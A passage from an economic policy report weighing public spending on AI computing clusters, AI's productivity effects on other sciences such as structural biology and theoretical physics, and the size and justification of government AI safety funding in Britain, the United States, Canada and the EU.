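At its 2030 target, AIRR would have twenty times as much computing power but only a fifth of its original share. To keep its share, it would need about 2,050 exaFLOPS by 2030, nearly five times the target. Without upgrades, a machine would keep about 1 per cent of its original share. These figures are rough because Epoch AI measures new chips sold, while AIRR's target covers all the chips it has in use. The two grow at about the same rate if sales keep rising steadily, but sales growth may slow, as it has since 2023.

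How much this loss matters depends on the research. A climate scientist who gets twenty times as much computing can run much more detailed simulations, whatever companies have bought in the meantime. But someone who studies how the newest AI systems behave can run fewer experiments at a realistic scale as the share falls, because that scale keeps rising. The promised twentyfold increase would therefore help most scientists much more than it would help researchers on advanced AI.

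Replacement is also a permanent expense. Buying a new £750 million machine every five years would cost £150 million a year before electricity. The second machine should cost less than the first because the building and power connection outlast the chips. At two-thirds of the price, replacement would still cost £100 million a year, more than the £88 million that the environment council will have in 2029–30 for projects that researchers propose. DSIT promises long-term funding with regular replacement to avoid another gap like Edinburgh's. This would benefit users, but it would commit part of future budgets in advance.

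### The American plan

*Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, the January 2023 report of the National AI Research Resource Task Force, recommended a shared pool of computing, data and training for the United States. It estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. That is about the same as Britain's £2 billion, although the American economy is seven or eight times as large.

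NSF started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. Companies and other federal agencies contributed some of the computing time. Contributions are a cheap way to begin, but they leave researchers dependent on firms whose models they may want to criticise.

The full plan would cost an average of $433 million a year. That is 45 per cent of what NSF counted as AI spending in 2025 and 66 per cent of what the White House has requested for AI at NSF in 2027. At the requested level, NSF would have to give up most of its other AI work to pay for the plan, including many of the grants to people who would use the machines. A national computing pool on that scale would need additional money from Congress, or much larger contributions from other agencies than a pilot requires.

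### Would something else help researchers more?

The British government's own estimates do not show that public computing is an especially good use of research money. A report it commissioned on AI computing puts the return at £6 for each pound of public spending, while DSIT claims an average of £8 in net benefits for each pound of public research spending. The methods probably differ, so these figures do not establish whether computing returns more or less than the average. Around two-fifths of AIRR users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, but they received the computing free, and the survey does not show how many would have found another way to do the work.

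Companies will always have far more chips. The largest cloud companies committed over $300 billion to computing in 2025 alone, more than a hundred times what Britain plans to spend by 2030. A university could not train a rival to the best commercial model even with all of AIRR. But much useful research needs less computing. By Khandelwal and colleagues' measurements, eight H100s need 32 days to train a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, or about 6,100 chip-hours. The smallest award in the 2026 Isambard-AI call would cover eight such runs, enough for researchers to change one thing at a time and measure the effect. Models of that size are far less capable than the best ones, so the results may not always apply to the best models.

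People who know how to use a cluster may be harder to find than chips. Besiroglu and colleagues note that large training runs need specialists in distributed computing, whom few academic groups employ. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that such knowledge can shorten training. With ordinary settings, four A100s would have needed 41 days to train the billion-parameter model, and better settings cut this to 18. Across their tests, better settings made training 4.3 times as fast on average.

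A small part of that gain would justify a large support team. In the AIRR example, making every job 10 per cent faster is worth about as much as 10 per cent more capacity, or £7 million a year, which would pay for 70 engineers at £100,000 each. DSIT plans a network of centres to provide skills, software and data, and its cloud pilot includes help from research engineers. Engineers can only improve the use of existing chips, though, and the requests for AIRR time suggest that chips are scarce as well. A government that cannot afford both at once should probably hire engineers first, until its users have stopped wasting chip-hours, and then buy more chips.

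Suppliers are certain to gain from a public cluster, whether or not the research succeeds. Machines account for 71 per cent of the cost in the AIRR example, and much of that goes to foreign chip makers. But a university that rents its computing also pays for those chips, along with the cloud company's profit, so this objection applies to nearly any spending on AI computing.

Governments can try to keep more of the money at home or spread it among more suppliers. Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, reports that EuroHPC chose Bull, a computer maker that France had recently renationalised, to lead a €387 million contract for the Lumi-AI supercomputer. Of the £750 million budget for its new machine, DSIT intends to spend £150 million on a commitment to buy novel chips for running AI models and £250 million on other specialised hardware. More than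 half of the budget would therefore go on equipment that many researchers have never used.

New kinds of chips need new software, and scientists can wait years for it. EPCC says the delay at Edinburgh at least gave researchers time to adapt many common programs to graphics chips, though much work remains. The £150 million commitment may be a reasonable way to help new chip makers, but it is industrial policy, and researchers will bear part of the loss if the chips prove hard to use.

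A subscription to a commercial model may help many scientists more than time on a cluster. The strongest models in 2026 belong to companies, and a chemist who wants help with code, literature or data analysis would gain little from training a weaker one. A funder could buy this access within a few months, with no building to maintain.

Access to a company's model is a poor substitute for public computing infrastructure when researchers need to see how a model works, retrain it on their own data or repeat an experiment years later. Companies can change or withdraw a model at any time. Patient records and other confidential data may have to stay on machines that a public body controls. Simulations of weather or materials need computing power whether or not a language model helps to write the program.

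Funders could find out which researchers prefer chip-hours and which prefer model access by offering them a choice between the two at equal value. The British cloud pilot may also produce useful evidence of what computing time achieves. Its rules provide for a ballot among eligible companies if demand greatly exceeds supply, and both winners and losers are expected to take part in the evaluation. Twenty winners are too few to detect a modest effect, and companies may respond differently from universities, but the same method would work for a larger AIRR call that had more good applications than it could support.

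## Whether AI spending does more for science than the research it replaces

Moving money to AI could leave other sciences better off even though they lose some funding. Biologists, chemists and astronomers can all use the same AI system, whereas a telescope mostly serves astronomers. If AI makes researchers in every field more productive, they could make more discoveries with slightly less funding. This is the best argument for putting AI first in a flat budget, and simple arithmetic shows how large the productivity gain would have to be.

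### The break-even gain

UKRI's AI line is due to grow by £280 million a year, which leaves about £9.5 billion for other research. Suppose that other research would otherwise have received the whole £280 million, that every pound spent on it is equally valuable, and that AI work is worth nothing apart from the help it gives other fields. That help makes up for the loss if it raises the productivity of the remaining research by:

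280 / 9,462 = 0.030, or 3 per cent

For someone who works 40 hours a week, this means saving about 70 minutes and spending them on equally useful research.

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. Let *M* be the sum moved and *R* the sum that remains. Suppose that a pound of the lost research was worth *u* times the average, and that a pound of AI work is worth *v* times the average in its own right. The gain needed is then:

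M(u − v) / R

In the first calculation, *u* is 1 and *v* is 0. If AI work is as valuable in itself as the research it replaces, *u* equals *v* and AI does not have to help other fields. A funder that cuts only its weakest projects makes *u* smaller than 1. But quick cuts usually fall on people who have not yet applied, and there is no obvious reason to expect their ideas to be worse than average.

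| Changed assumption | Gain needed in other research |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| A pound of AI work is itself worth half a pound of average research | 1.5% |
| The lost research was worth half the average | 1.5% |
| The lost research was worth twice the average | 5.9% |
| Only a third of the remaining research can use AI | 8.9% in that third |
| Companies would have provided nine-tenths of the gain anyway | 30% in total |

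The last row makes the most difference. Scientists already use AI systems that companies sell or give away, and would go on using them if UKRI had no AI budget line, so only the gain that public money adds can count towards the 3 per cent.

The target is much easier to reach if the results last. If one year's £280 million paid for a dataset that scientists used for ten years, a gain of 0.3 per cent a year would be enough. If it paid for chips that needed replacing after five years, the gain would have to be about 0.6 per cent a year.

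### Weinberg's criteria

It is hard to justify valuing a pound spent on particle physics the same as a pound spent on chemistry, though doing so is convenient. *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964), an essay first published in 1963, offered a way to compare fields. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, expected science to demand more money than society could provide, forcing governments to choose between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography.

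Weinberg's internal criteria cover how well a field does its work, based on whether it is ready for rapid progress and whether its scientists are good. Specialists can judge this, but they tend to approve of their own field. The external criteria therefore cover the field's value to everyone else, based on its technological, social and scientific merit. Weinberg defined the field with the most scientific merit, other things being equal, as the one that contributes most to neighbouring disciplines and "illuminates most brightly" what they study.

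AI does very well on technological merit and on its contribution to neighbouring scientific fields. It is less clear how much it improves understanding in those fields, since a model can accurately predict a protein's shape without explaining why the protein folds that way. AI's social merit depends on how people use it.

Particle physics does worse on technology, because few of its discoveries have practical uses. Its machines have done much more for other sciences. For example, the synchrotrons that biologists use to study proteins grew out of particle accelerators. A defender of particle physics can count this in its favour, but a critic can reply that a government could now pay for synchrotrons directly, without searching for new particles.

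Particle physicists disputed Weinberg's judgement from the start. In Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two open letters*, Victor Weisskopf, then head of CERN, accepted all three external criteria and the definition of scientific merit, but rejected Weinberg's conclusions about high-energy physics. So two well-informed people could agree on the criteria and still disagree about the budget.

The criteria also rank whole fields, while a budget decision usually moves a few per cent of the money between them. AI may have far more merit than particle physics and still gain less from the next £10 million, because companies already spend so much on it. Weinberg asked separately whether universities, government laboratories or industry should receive the money. AI could deserve priority as a field without needing much money from a research council.

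### Mathematics and theoretical physics

The most striking evidence for a gain comes from mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents (language models that can also use software tools) solved important open problems in 2026. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and carried a $1 million prize. Another was a conjecture about how connections spread through a random grid. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics.

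These results matter a great deal to mathematicians, but they directly add little towards the 3 per cent rise in total research output. A field that receives 1 per cent of the research budget would have to quadruple its output to raise the total by 3 per cent. A larger effect would have to come from other fields using the new mathematics, which may take years.

Ordinary calculations are closer to what most theorists do each week. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. The researchers gave the problems to five agents without hints, first with web access and then without.

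| Model behind the agent | Solved with the web | Solved without it | Cost per problem with the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

The researchers at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had made several more mistakes, but when they checked, the errors were in the human experts' solutions. Each agent attempted the full set only once, so differences of a few problems mean little, but the gap between the first two models and the last two is too large to be chance.

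None of the 50 problems was a major open question. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies a known method to a new case. They add that agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A physicist has to form a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation an agent can do. In the researchers' experience, agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and the new problems they suggest focus on details that people find uninteresting.

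The share of research that consists of such calculations limits the gain. If they take up a fraction *c* of a theorist's time and AI reduces that time to nothing, output can rise by at most:

c / (1 − c)

The result is 3.1 per cent when *c* is 3 per cent, just above the break-even gain, and 25 per cent when *c* is 20 per cent. Many theorists probably spend more than 3 per cent of their time on calculations, so breaking even looks easy for them. It is harder for a laboratory that has to wait for cells to grow or for telescope time. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth repeats a comparison of speeding up science with AI to widening a road that leads to a tollbooth.

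New researchers also lose opportunities for training. Until recently, some of the 50 problems would have made good first projects, in which they learned the methods and obtained an original result. Chandra and colleagues think supervisors can now assign these problems only as exercises. If young physicists learn less as a result, weaker research later will offset part of today's gain.

### Buying access or building capacity

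Companies built all five models in the test, and OpenAI and Anthropic published the Navier–Stokes and random-grid proofs. A government that wants its scientists to have these abilities can therefore buy them. A university could download and run only two of the models, DeepSeek and GLM, on a public cluster, and they solved about half as many problems as the leaders. Larger downloadable models might do better, but the result does not support building a cluster for this kind of help.

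Access is also cheap compared with the sums that UKRI is moving. If a funder paid £1,000 a year for each of 50,000 researchers, the total would be £50 million, and other research would need to become only 0.5 per cent more productive to offset the cost. At GPT-6 Astra's price, £1,000 would pay for more than 500 calculations like those in the test.

Some of those researchers would have found the money anyway, so the funder should not claim all their gains. A subscription also cannot do everything a public machine can. Still, the success of company models is a much better argument for spending £50 million on access than £280 million on everything in an AI budget line. Chandra and colleagues expect harder problems to need more resources, which could put physicists at poorer institutions at a disadvantage. Paying for those physicists' access would address that directly.

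### What AlphaFold changed in the laboratory

Research on protein structure provides the best evidence from a laboratory science, because biologists have recorded their results in the same form for decades. A protein's shape helps determine what it does, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shape from the protein's genetic sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. The company also released hundreds of thousands of predictions for free, and later more than 200 million.

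Scientists who adopted AlphaFold2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures than other structural biologists, according to Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) in *AI in Science*. But individual researchers published only 2.5 per cent more papers and laboratories 5.1 per cent more. These increases were about the same as for people who adopted other leading methods, including some that did not use AI. Structural biology suits AI unusually well, yet the effect on individual researchers' papers was slightly below the 3 per cent target. Paper counts are a crude measure of productivity, however, and papers that built on AlphaFold2 received more citations.

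Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the field's overall rate of solving structures by experiment had hardly changed. The two results may be compatible. Papers that cite AlphaFold2 accounted for 20.5 per cent of new structures in 2024, according to Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. If AlphaFold2 had made the scientists who reported those structures 47 per cent more productive, the field's total would be about 7 per cent higher than without it. A rise of that size, spread over several years, would be easy to miss. The adopters may also have become more productive without AlphaFold2, although Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match them with similar researchers.

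AlphaFold2 had a clearer effect on what other biologists studied. In a natural experiment, Hill and Stein compared proteins whose shape biologists already knew, which gained little from the predictions, with the rest, which gained a lot. After 2021, research on the second group rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the first. This shift could have happened without any increase in total research. Early drug development did not shift in the same way, though the data on it are noisy and omit much of what companies do. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists need more basic research on these proteins before they can use them as drug targets. An AI tool can therefore make other basic research more useful, which is a reason not to cut that research to pay for the tool.

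A company developed AlphaFold2 and gave it away, so no research council had to give up £280 million for it. AlphaFold2 shows what AI can do for a science, but it is weak evidence that public spending on AI would do the same.

### Does AI narrow research?

When AI increases scientific output, it may also reduce the variety of research. The main evidence is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study of 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. The researchers trained a language model that identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

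The researchers measured variety by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how far each batch spread. The batches of AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were following up the same popular result without building on one another's work.

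The threefold difference in papers is far too large to use as an estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Successful scientists with good data and many collaborators may be more likely to try AI. The difference remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's figure of 2.5 per cent is a more cautious guide, though it covers only one tool.

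The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole covers 4.63 per cent fewer subjects than before. AI papers can reduce the range of subjects that scientists study only if they replace other papers. Narrowing is therefore a greater danger in a flat budget than in one that grows enough to pay for AI.

Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and had almost no relation to funders' priorities. A funder worried about AI narrowing the range of research topics could pay for data in neglected areas. The study also found that teams using AI had two junior members on average, compared with nearly three on teams that didn't. Having fewer junior members may save money, but it leaves fewer positions in which new researchers can train.

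Most of the AI in those papers was older than today's language models. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for more recent changes by measuring how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers overlapped, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. By this measure, variety hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In the health and life sciences, it appeared to fall sharply after 2022, but most of the fall came from standard wording about licences and authors' roles. Computer science became steadily less varied from 2015 onwards, as researchers gathered around subjects such as deep learning.

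This is reassuring about the years up to 2025, but it is weaker evidence about agents that choose their own questions, because few scientists used them then. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had such agents generate 219,655 research ideas and found them more alike than human papers in the same areas. The ideas were also closer to the papers the agents started from than later human work was. Scientists can ignore dull suggestions, so a narrow set of ideas need not lead to narrow research. The risk would grow if funders paid for agents to carry out many of their own ideas.

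AlphaFold2 had the opposite effect. The share of structural biology projects studying new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and Sun and colleagues found that the fall stopped after 2021. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold2 and in proteins for which its predictions were most reliable.

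Sun and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let *z* be the distance between a possible project and what scientists already know. A tool changes the project's chance of success from *h*pre to *h*post, so its benefit is:

r(z) = hpost(z) / hpre(z)

If *r* falls as *z* rises, the tool helps most with familiar subjects and draws scientists towards them. If *r* rises with *z*, the tool makes unfamiliar subjects less risky. AlphaFold2 seems to be of the second type because it works well even for proteins that do not resemble any with a known shape. Anyone awarding AI grants could therefore ask whether the proposed tool helps most where data are plentiful or where they are scarce.

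### The public archive behind AlphaFold

AlphaFold2 could learn to predict protein structures because other scientists had spent half a century measuring them. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that then held more than 170,000 structures, according to *Structural biology*, a review of the field. The archive opened in 1971 and now holds more than 250,000 structures, as Biester, Zardecki and colleagues report in *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research* (2026).

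Governments paid for much of this. In *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, Berman and Burley list the US National Science Foundation, National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy among the archive's current funders, along with two British research councils, the European Union and Japanese agencies. They estimate that repeating the experiments behind the 214,070 structures it held in 2023 would cost about $21 billion, or $98,000 each. At that price, repeating the experiments behind the structures used to train AlphaFold2 would cost nearly $17 billion. Both have long worked for the archive, and the cost of repeating an experiment is not the same as its value. Even so, probably no company would have paid that much for data its competitors could use.

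Keeping the data costs very little by comparison. The American centre spent about $420 to check and archive each new structure in 2023, and about $10 a year to preserve each existing one. The archive also depended on researchers depositing their data, which was voluntary at first. After structural biologists petitioned for a requirement and published guidelines in 1989, most journals eventually made this a requirement. Without it, many of the measurements might have stayed in individual laboratories.

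The archive also depended on fields unrelated to AI. Bright X-rays from synchrotrons helped biologists solve many of the structures. In Britain, the council responsible for the Diamond synchrotron is now cutting its spending on shared facilities while UKRI expands its AI budget. A small cut of this kind could slow the collection of data for later models, although it will not stop anyone from training a model.

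Experiments are still needed to test predictions. In the CASP contest, held since 1994, research groups predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published, so the groups can't fit their models to known answers. More than 100 research centres took part in the 2026 contest, and the organisers again relied on structures that laboratories were about to solve, according to CASP (2026).

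### Whether cuts to basic research would hold back AI

AlphaFold2's history supports the claim that cutting basic research undermines AI, but only for some kinds of AI and over a long period. Scientists deposited 17,063 structures in the Protein Data Bank in 2023. If they produced 3 per cent fewer, the archive would gain about 500 fewer structures a year, which would hardly affect a model trained on more than 170,000. The larger danger is that a funder with little uncommitted money never starts the next archive. Nobody in 1971 could have cited AlphaFold2 as a reason to fund the Protein Data Bank, and a new collection of measurements in ecology or materials science might look just as unpromising beside an AI project that is due to produce results in three years.

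Defenders of the AI budget line can reply that AI now advances mainly in companies, which build most of the largest models and built the ones behind the results of 2026. Progress in mathematics also needs no laboratory, because a computer can check a proof and feed the result back to the model. The reply is probably right for general-purpose models over the next few years, since a modest cut to British physics grants would make no noticeable difference to them.

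The reply is much weaker for AI that has to predict how cells, materials or the climate behave, because a computer can't check those predictions unless someone has made the measurements. Companies can pay for experiments where they expect a profit, as in drug development, but they have less reason to measure proteins of no commercial interest and publish the results. Companies also hire people whose training was funded by public grants.

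The reply also weakens the case for public spending on AI. If companies will improve AI whatever governments do, other sciences will receive most of the benefit without that spending. To break even, public money would then have to raise productivity by 3 per cent on top of what company models already provide (last row of the break-even table).

AI spending is most likely to do more for science than the research it replaces where companies leave gaps, such as in open data, experiments that test AI's predictions, and help for scientists who do not yet know how to use the tools. Much of that work takes place in biology, chemistry and physics departments. An AI budget line that paid for it could return some of the money to the fields that lost it, and a funder could reasonably count the same grant as AI or as biology. An AI budget line spent mostly on building models like those companies already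 sell would be much less likely to make up for the research it replaced.

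## Public money for AI safety research: how much there is and the case for more

Companies may also leave a gap in safety research, which governments fund in two main ways. They employ specialists to test AI models and advise ministers on the risks, and they give grants to outside researchers to find ways to make later models safer. Most of the money goes to the institutes that do the testing, but many of the arguments for more funding are about the outside research.

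### Britain's institute and its grants

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

Until October 2026, the government planned to let the institute's budget shrink. DSIT gave it £66 million in 2025–26 and planned to give it £60 million a year after that to maintain current operations. At the Treasury's assumed rate of inflation, the institute would have lost 16 per cent of its buying power by 2029–30. Over the same years, DSIT planned to more than double the budget of its agency for high-risk research, so it could have given the institute more.

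The government then added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year if spread evenly over the three years from April 2027. Even if all £120 million came from other science funding, it would account for only about an eighth of the £1 billion that Coe expects the science ministry to lose in capital cuts.

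The institute's main grant programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with grants of up to £1 million and £5 million of credits for Amazon's cloud service, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). By February 2026 it had £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. British taxpayers paid for only part of this. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic, several philanthropic funds and public bodies in Canada and Australia also contributed.

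The AI Security Institute also runs a Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Applicants must propose research that would not happen without the money. This is the right condition for avoiding funding existing work under a new label, though reviewers can't easily check whether a proposal meets it.

The government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026. The institute later wrote on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had prepared for a second round could not count on one. This uncertainty makes it harder for universities to hire in the field.

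### The American centre

For 2026, Congress provided "no less than" $55 million for AI research at the standards agency NIST and "up to" $10 million for the AI testing centre inside it, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. House members cited both sums in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), when they asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in 2027.

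The White House's 2027 budget request would bring the centre's total to $27 million according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), or $28 million according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The higher figure seems to include about $0.9 million of general adjustments to NIST's AI budget.

About $11 million of the increase would pay for testing American and foreign AI systems for abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would fund publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

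The same request would cut NIST's work on quantum technology by $28 million and on biotechnology by $19 million. The $17 million it would add for AI at NIST could have covered 36 per cent of those two cuts. This is a small, fairly clear case of AI testing competing with other science for money, but most of the pressure comes from the White House's plan to cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million.

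Congress has not settled the funding for 2027. The House committee's bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the White House requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the Senate bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no separate figure for the centre.

A separate bill would give the centre a permanent basis in law. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a version that authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is less than the White House had already requested for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal in committee, conceding that it was "not possible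 right now to know exactly how much money is required". Tech Jack Solutions reported that a draft bill he and the Democrat Lori Trahan had released earlier in June also included $100 million.

### Canada, the European Union and NSF

Canada set up an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute supports projects that the government chooses and projects that researchers propose. It also contributes to Britain's Alignment Project, so adding the two countries' spending counts some of the money twice.

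The EU's AI Office is mainly a regulator, supervising general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing these models' risks. That contract is the only part of the office's spending that is easy to classify as safety research, because the office's staff also write guidance, enforce the law and promote AI.

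The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in 2023 through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which the foundation Open Philanthropy helped fund. NSF also supports safety research through ordinary computer science grants, but does not publish a total.

| Body or programme | Main activity | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and its own research | £60m a year to 2029–30, plus £120m announced in October 2026 |
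| Alignment Project | Open research grants | £27m for the first round, partly private |
| US centre at NIST | Testing | Up to $10m in 2026; $27m–$28m requested for 2027 |
| NSF's safety programme | Open research grants | $10.9m in 2023, partly private |
| Canadian institute | Both | C$50m over five years |
| EU AI Office | Regulation | About €9m for technical help |

Only the British figures allow a reasonable estimate of safety's share of public AI spending. UKRI's AI line and the institute's original budget total £1,824 million over four years, of which the institute accounts for 13 per cent. If the extra £120 million falls in the same period, the institute's share rises to 19 per cent. This estimate counts all of the institute's spending as safety spending and none of UKRI's, although trustworthy AI is one of the six priorities in UKRI's AI strategy.

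Open grants are a much smaller part. The whole first round of the Alignment Project, including the private money, equals 1.7 per cent of UKRI's AI budget line. In the United States, the centre's $10 million is about 0.2 per cent of what the federal government counted as AI research in 2025. The full share for safety research is higher, because the count includes an unknown amount of it at other agencies. Scientific American reported that the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, and the 2027 request for the centre is also tiny compared with that.

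### The public-good argument

The case for spending more public money rests on four premises:

1. Rivals share the benefit of safety findings, so each company spends too little on them.
2. Companies should not be the only judges of their own products.
3. Governments need staff who can check what companies claim.
4. The research has to come before the systems it concerns.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to make users pay. A published method for detecting deception in AI models fits this description. Suppose the method costs *C* to develop and is worth *B* to everyone together, and that the company which develops it receives a share *s* of the benefit. The research is worth doing if *B* is greater than *C*, but the company will pay for it only if:

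s × B > C

If *s* is one-fifth, a project that costs £1 million has to be worth more than £5 million to society before the company gains from it. Projects worth between £1 million and £5 million would benefit society, but no company acting alone would fund them.

The argument is convincing for standard tests, for methods that work on any company's models and for research on harms to people who are not customers. It is much less convincing for work that makes one company's product more reliable. Customers will pay for an assistant that follows instructions and does not delete their files, so *s* may be close to 1.

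Companies can also pool their money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund that leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in 2023. It has a little over $10 million, less than 0.01 per cent of private investment in AI in 2024. We would expect such a small fund if safety research is a public good, because each company gains by letting the others pay. But the fund's size shows little about total company spending on safety, since companies do most of this work themselves and rarely publish its cost.

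Both supporters and opponents of more public funding can cite OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project. The British government may have persuaded the company to pay for research it would not have funded alone, or OpenAI may have moved the money from grants it would have given anyway.

### Who checks the products

A company that tests its own model has a reason to prefer a good result, especially when a rival is about to release something similar. ABC News compares AI with cars, which the American road safety agency crash-tests, sharing the results with the public. In September 2026, by contrast, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

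This is a good argument for independent testing, but a government laboratory is not always independent. The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its evaluations and has no permanent leader. One director lasted days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

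A larger budget would not solve any of this. If the centre tested twice as many models and published nothing, ministers might learn more, but researchers and customers would still have only the companies' accounts. Congress could make part of any increase conditional on publishing the results, except for details that would help an attacker.

Britain's arrangement has a different weakness, which is its reliance on AI companies. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon also support it. A researcher whose results embarrass one of these companies may worry about getting the next grant. An advisory board made up mostly of academics should reduce this risk, but public money without company contributions would reduce it further.

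Governments would need technical staff even if they funded no safety research. A health ministry that buys an AI system has to judge the seller's claims, and a minister considering new rules needs to know what the latest models can do. Paying for such staff has unusually broad support. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money, though the company could benefit if a respected public body vouched for its models.

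Staffing needs probably justify budgets of tens of millions of dollars a year, not hundreds of millions. The White House's 2027 request would create 34 posts for NIST's AI work. If the whole $16 million increase for the centre went to those posts, that would be about $470,000 per post, enough for a good salary and a lot of computing. The number of important models also limits how many testers a government can use. But tests may cost more as models take on longer tasks, so a budget that is enough in 2027 could be too small by 2030.

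### Research before the systems exist

Supporters of early funding argue that a safety method is of little use if it arrives after the systems it was meant for. This argument also affects which projects a government should choose. Suppose there is an even chance that a dangerous type of system will appear within three years, and that the risk is the same each year. A three-year project then has a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time, while a one-year project has a 79 per cent chance. The Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to first awards, and a delay of that length would reduce the one-year project's chance to 69 per cent.

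Research can also come too early, because researchers studying how to control a system that nobody has built may make wrong assumptions about how it will work. Some of the 2023 safety research that used small models may not apply to the AI agents of 2026, which can work for hours and use other software.

A funder can reduce this problem by prioritising work that should remain useful whatever companies build, such as ways to check whether a test detects the behaviour it is meant to. It could also hold back some money for problems that appear later. UKRI has set its AI budget to 2030 but has not published how much will go to safety, so it may still be able to do this.

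### The proposal to spend a third

The best-known target for safety spending comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. The article called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated the share at about 2 per cent in the same year.

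These estimates show that safety is a small part of AI research, but not that a third would be the right amount. The target is a judgment about priorities and is not based on the costs of particular projects. The share of papers is also a poor guide to the share of money, because one large experiment can cost more than a hundred theoretical papers. The target also covers "ethical use", which can include research on privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs, while the estimates for papers cover a narrower subject.

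A third of UKRI's £1,584 million AI line would be £528 million over four years, or £132 million a year. If UKRI took this sum from within the AI line, physics and biology would lose nothing, but there would be less money for other AI research and for supporting companies. Three large items that UKRI has already named may use £423 million of the line, so spending £528 million on safety would leave about £630 million for everything else. If UKRI kept its other AI plans and took the £132 million a year from the rest of its budget, other research would lose about 1.4 per cent in 2029–30.

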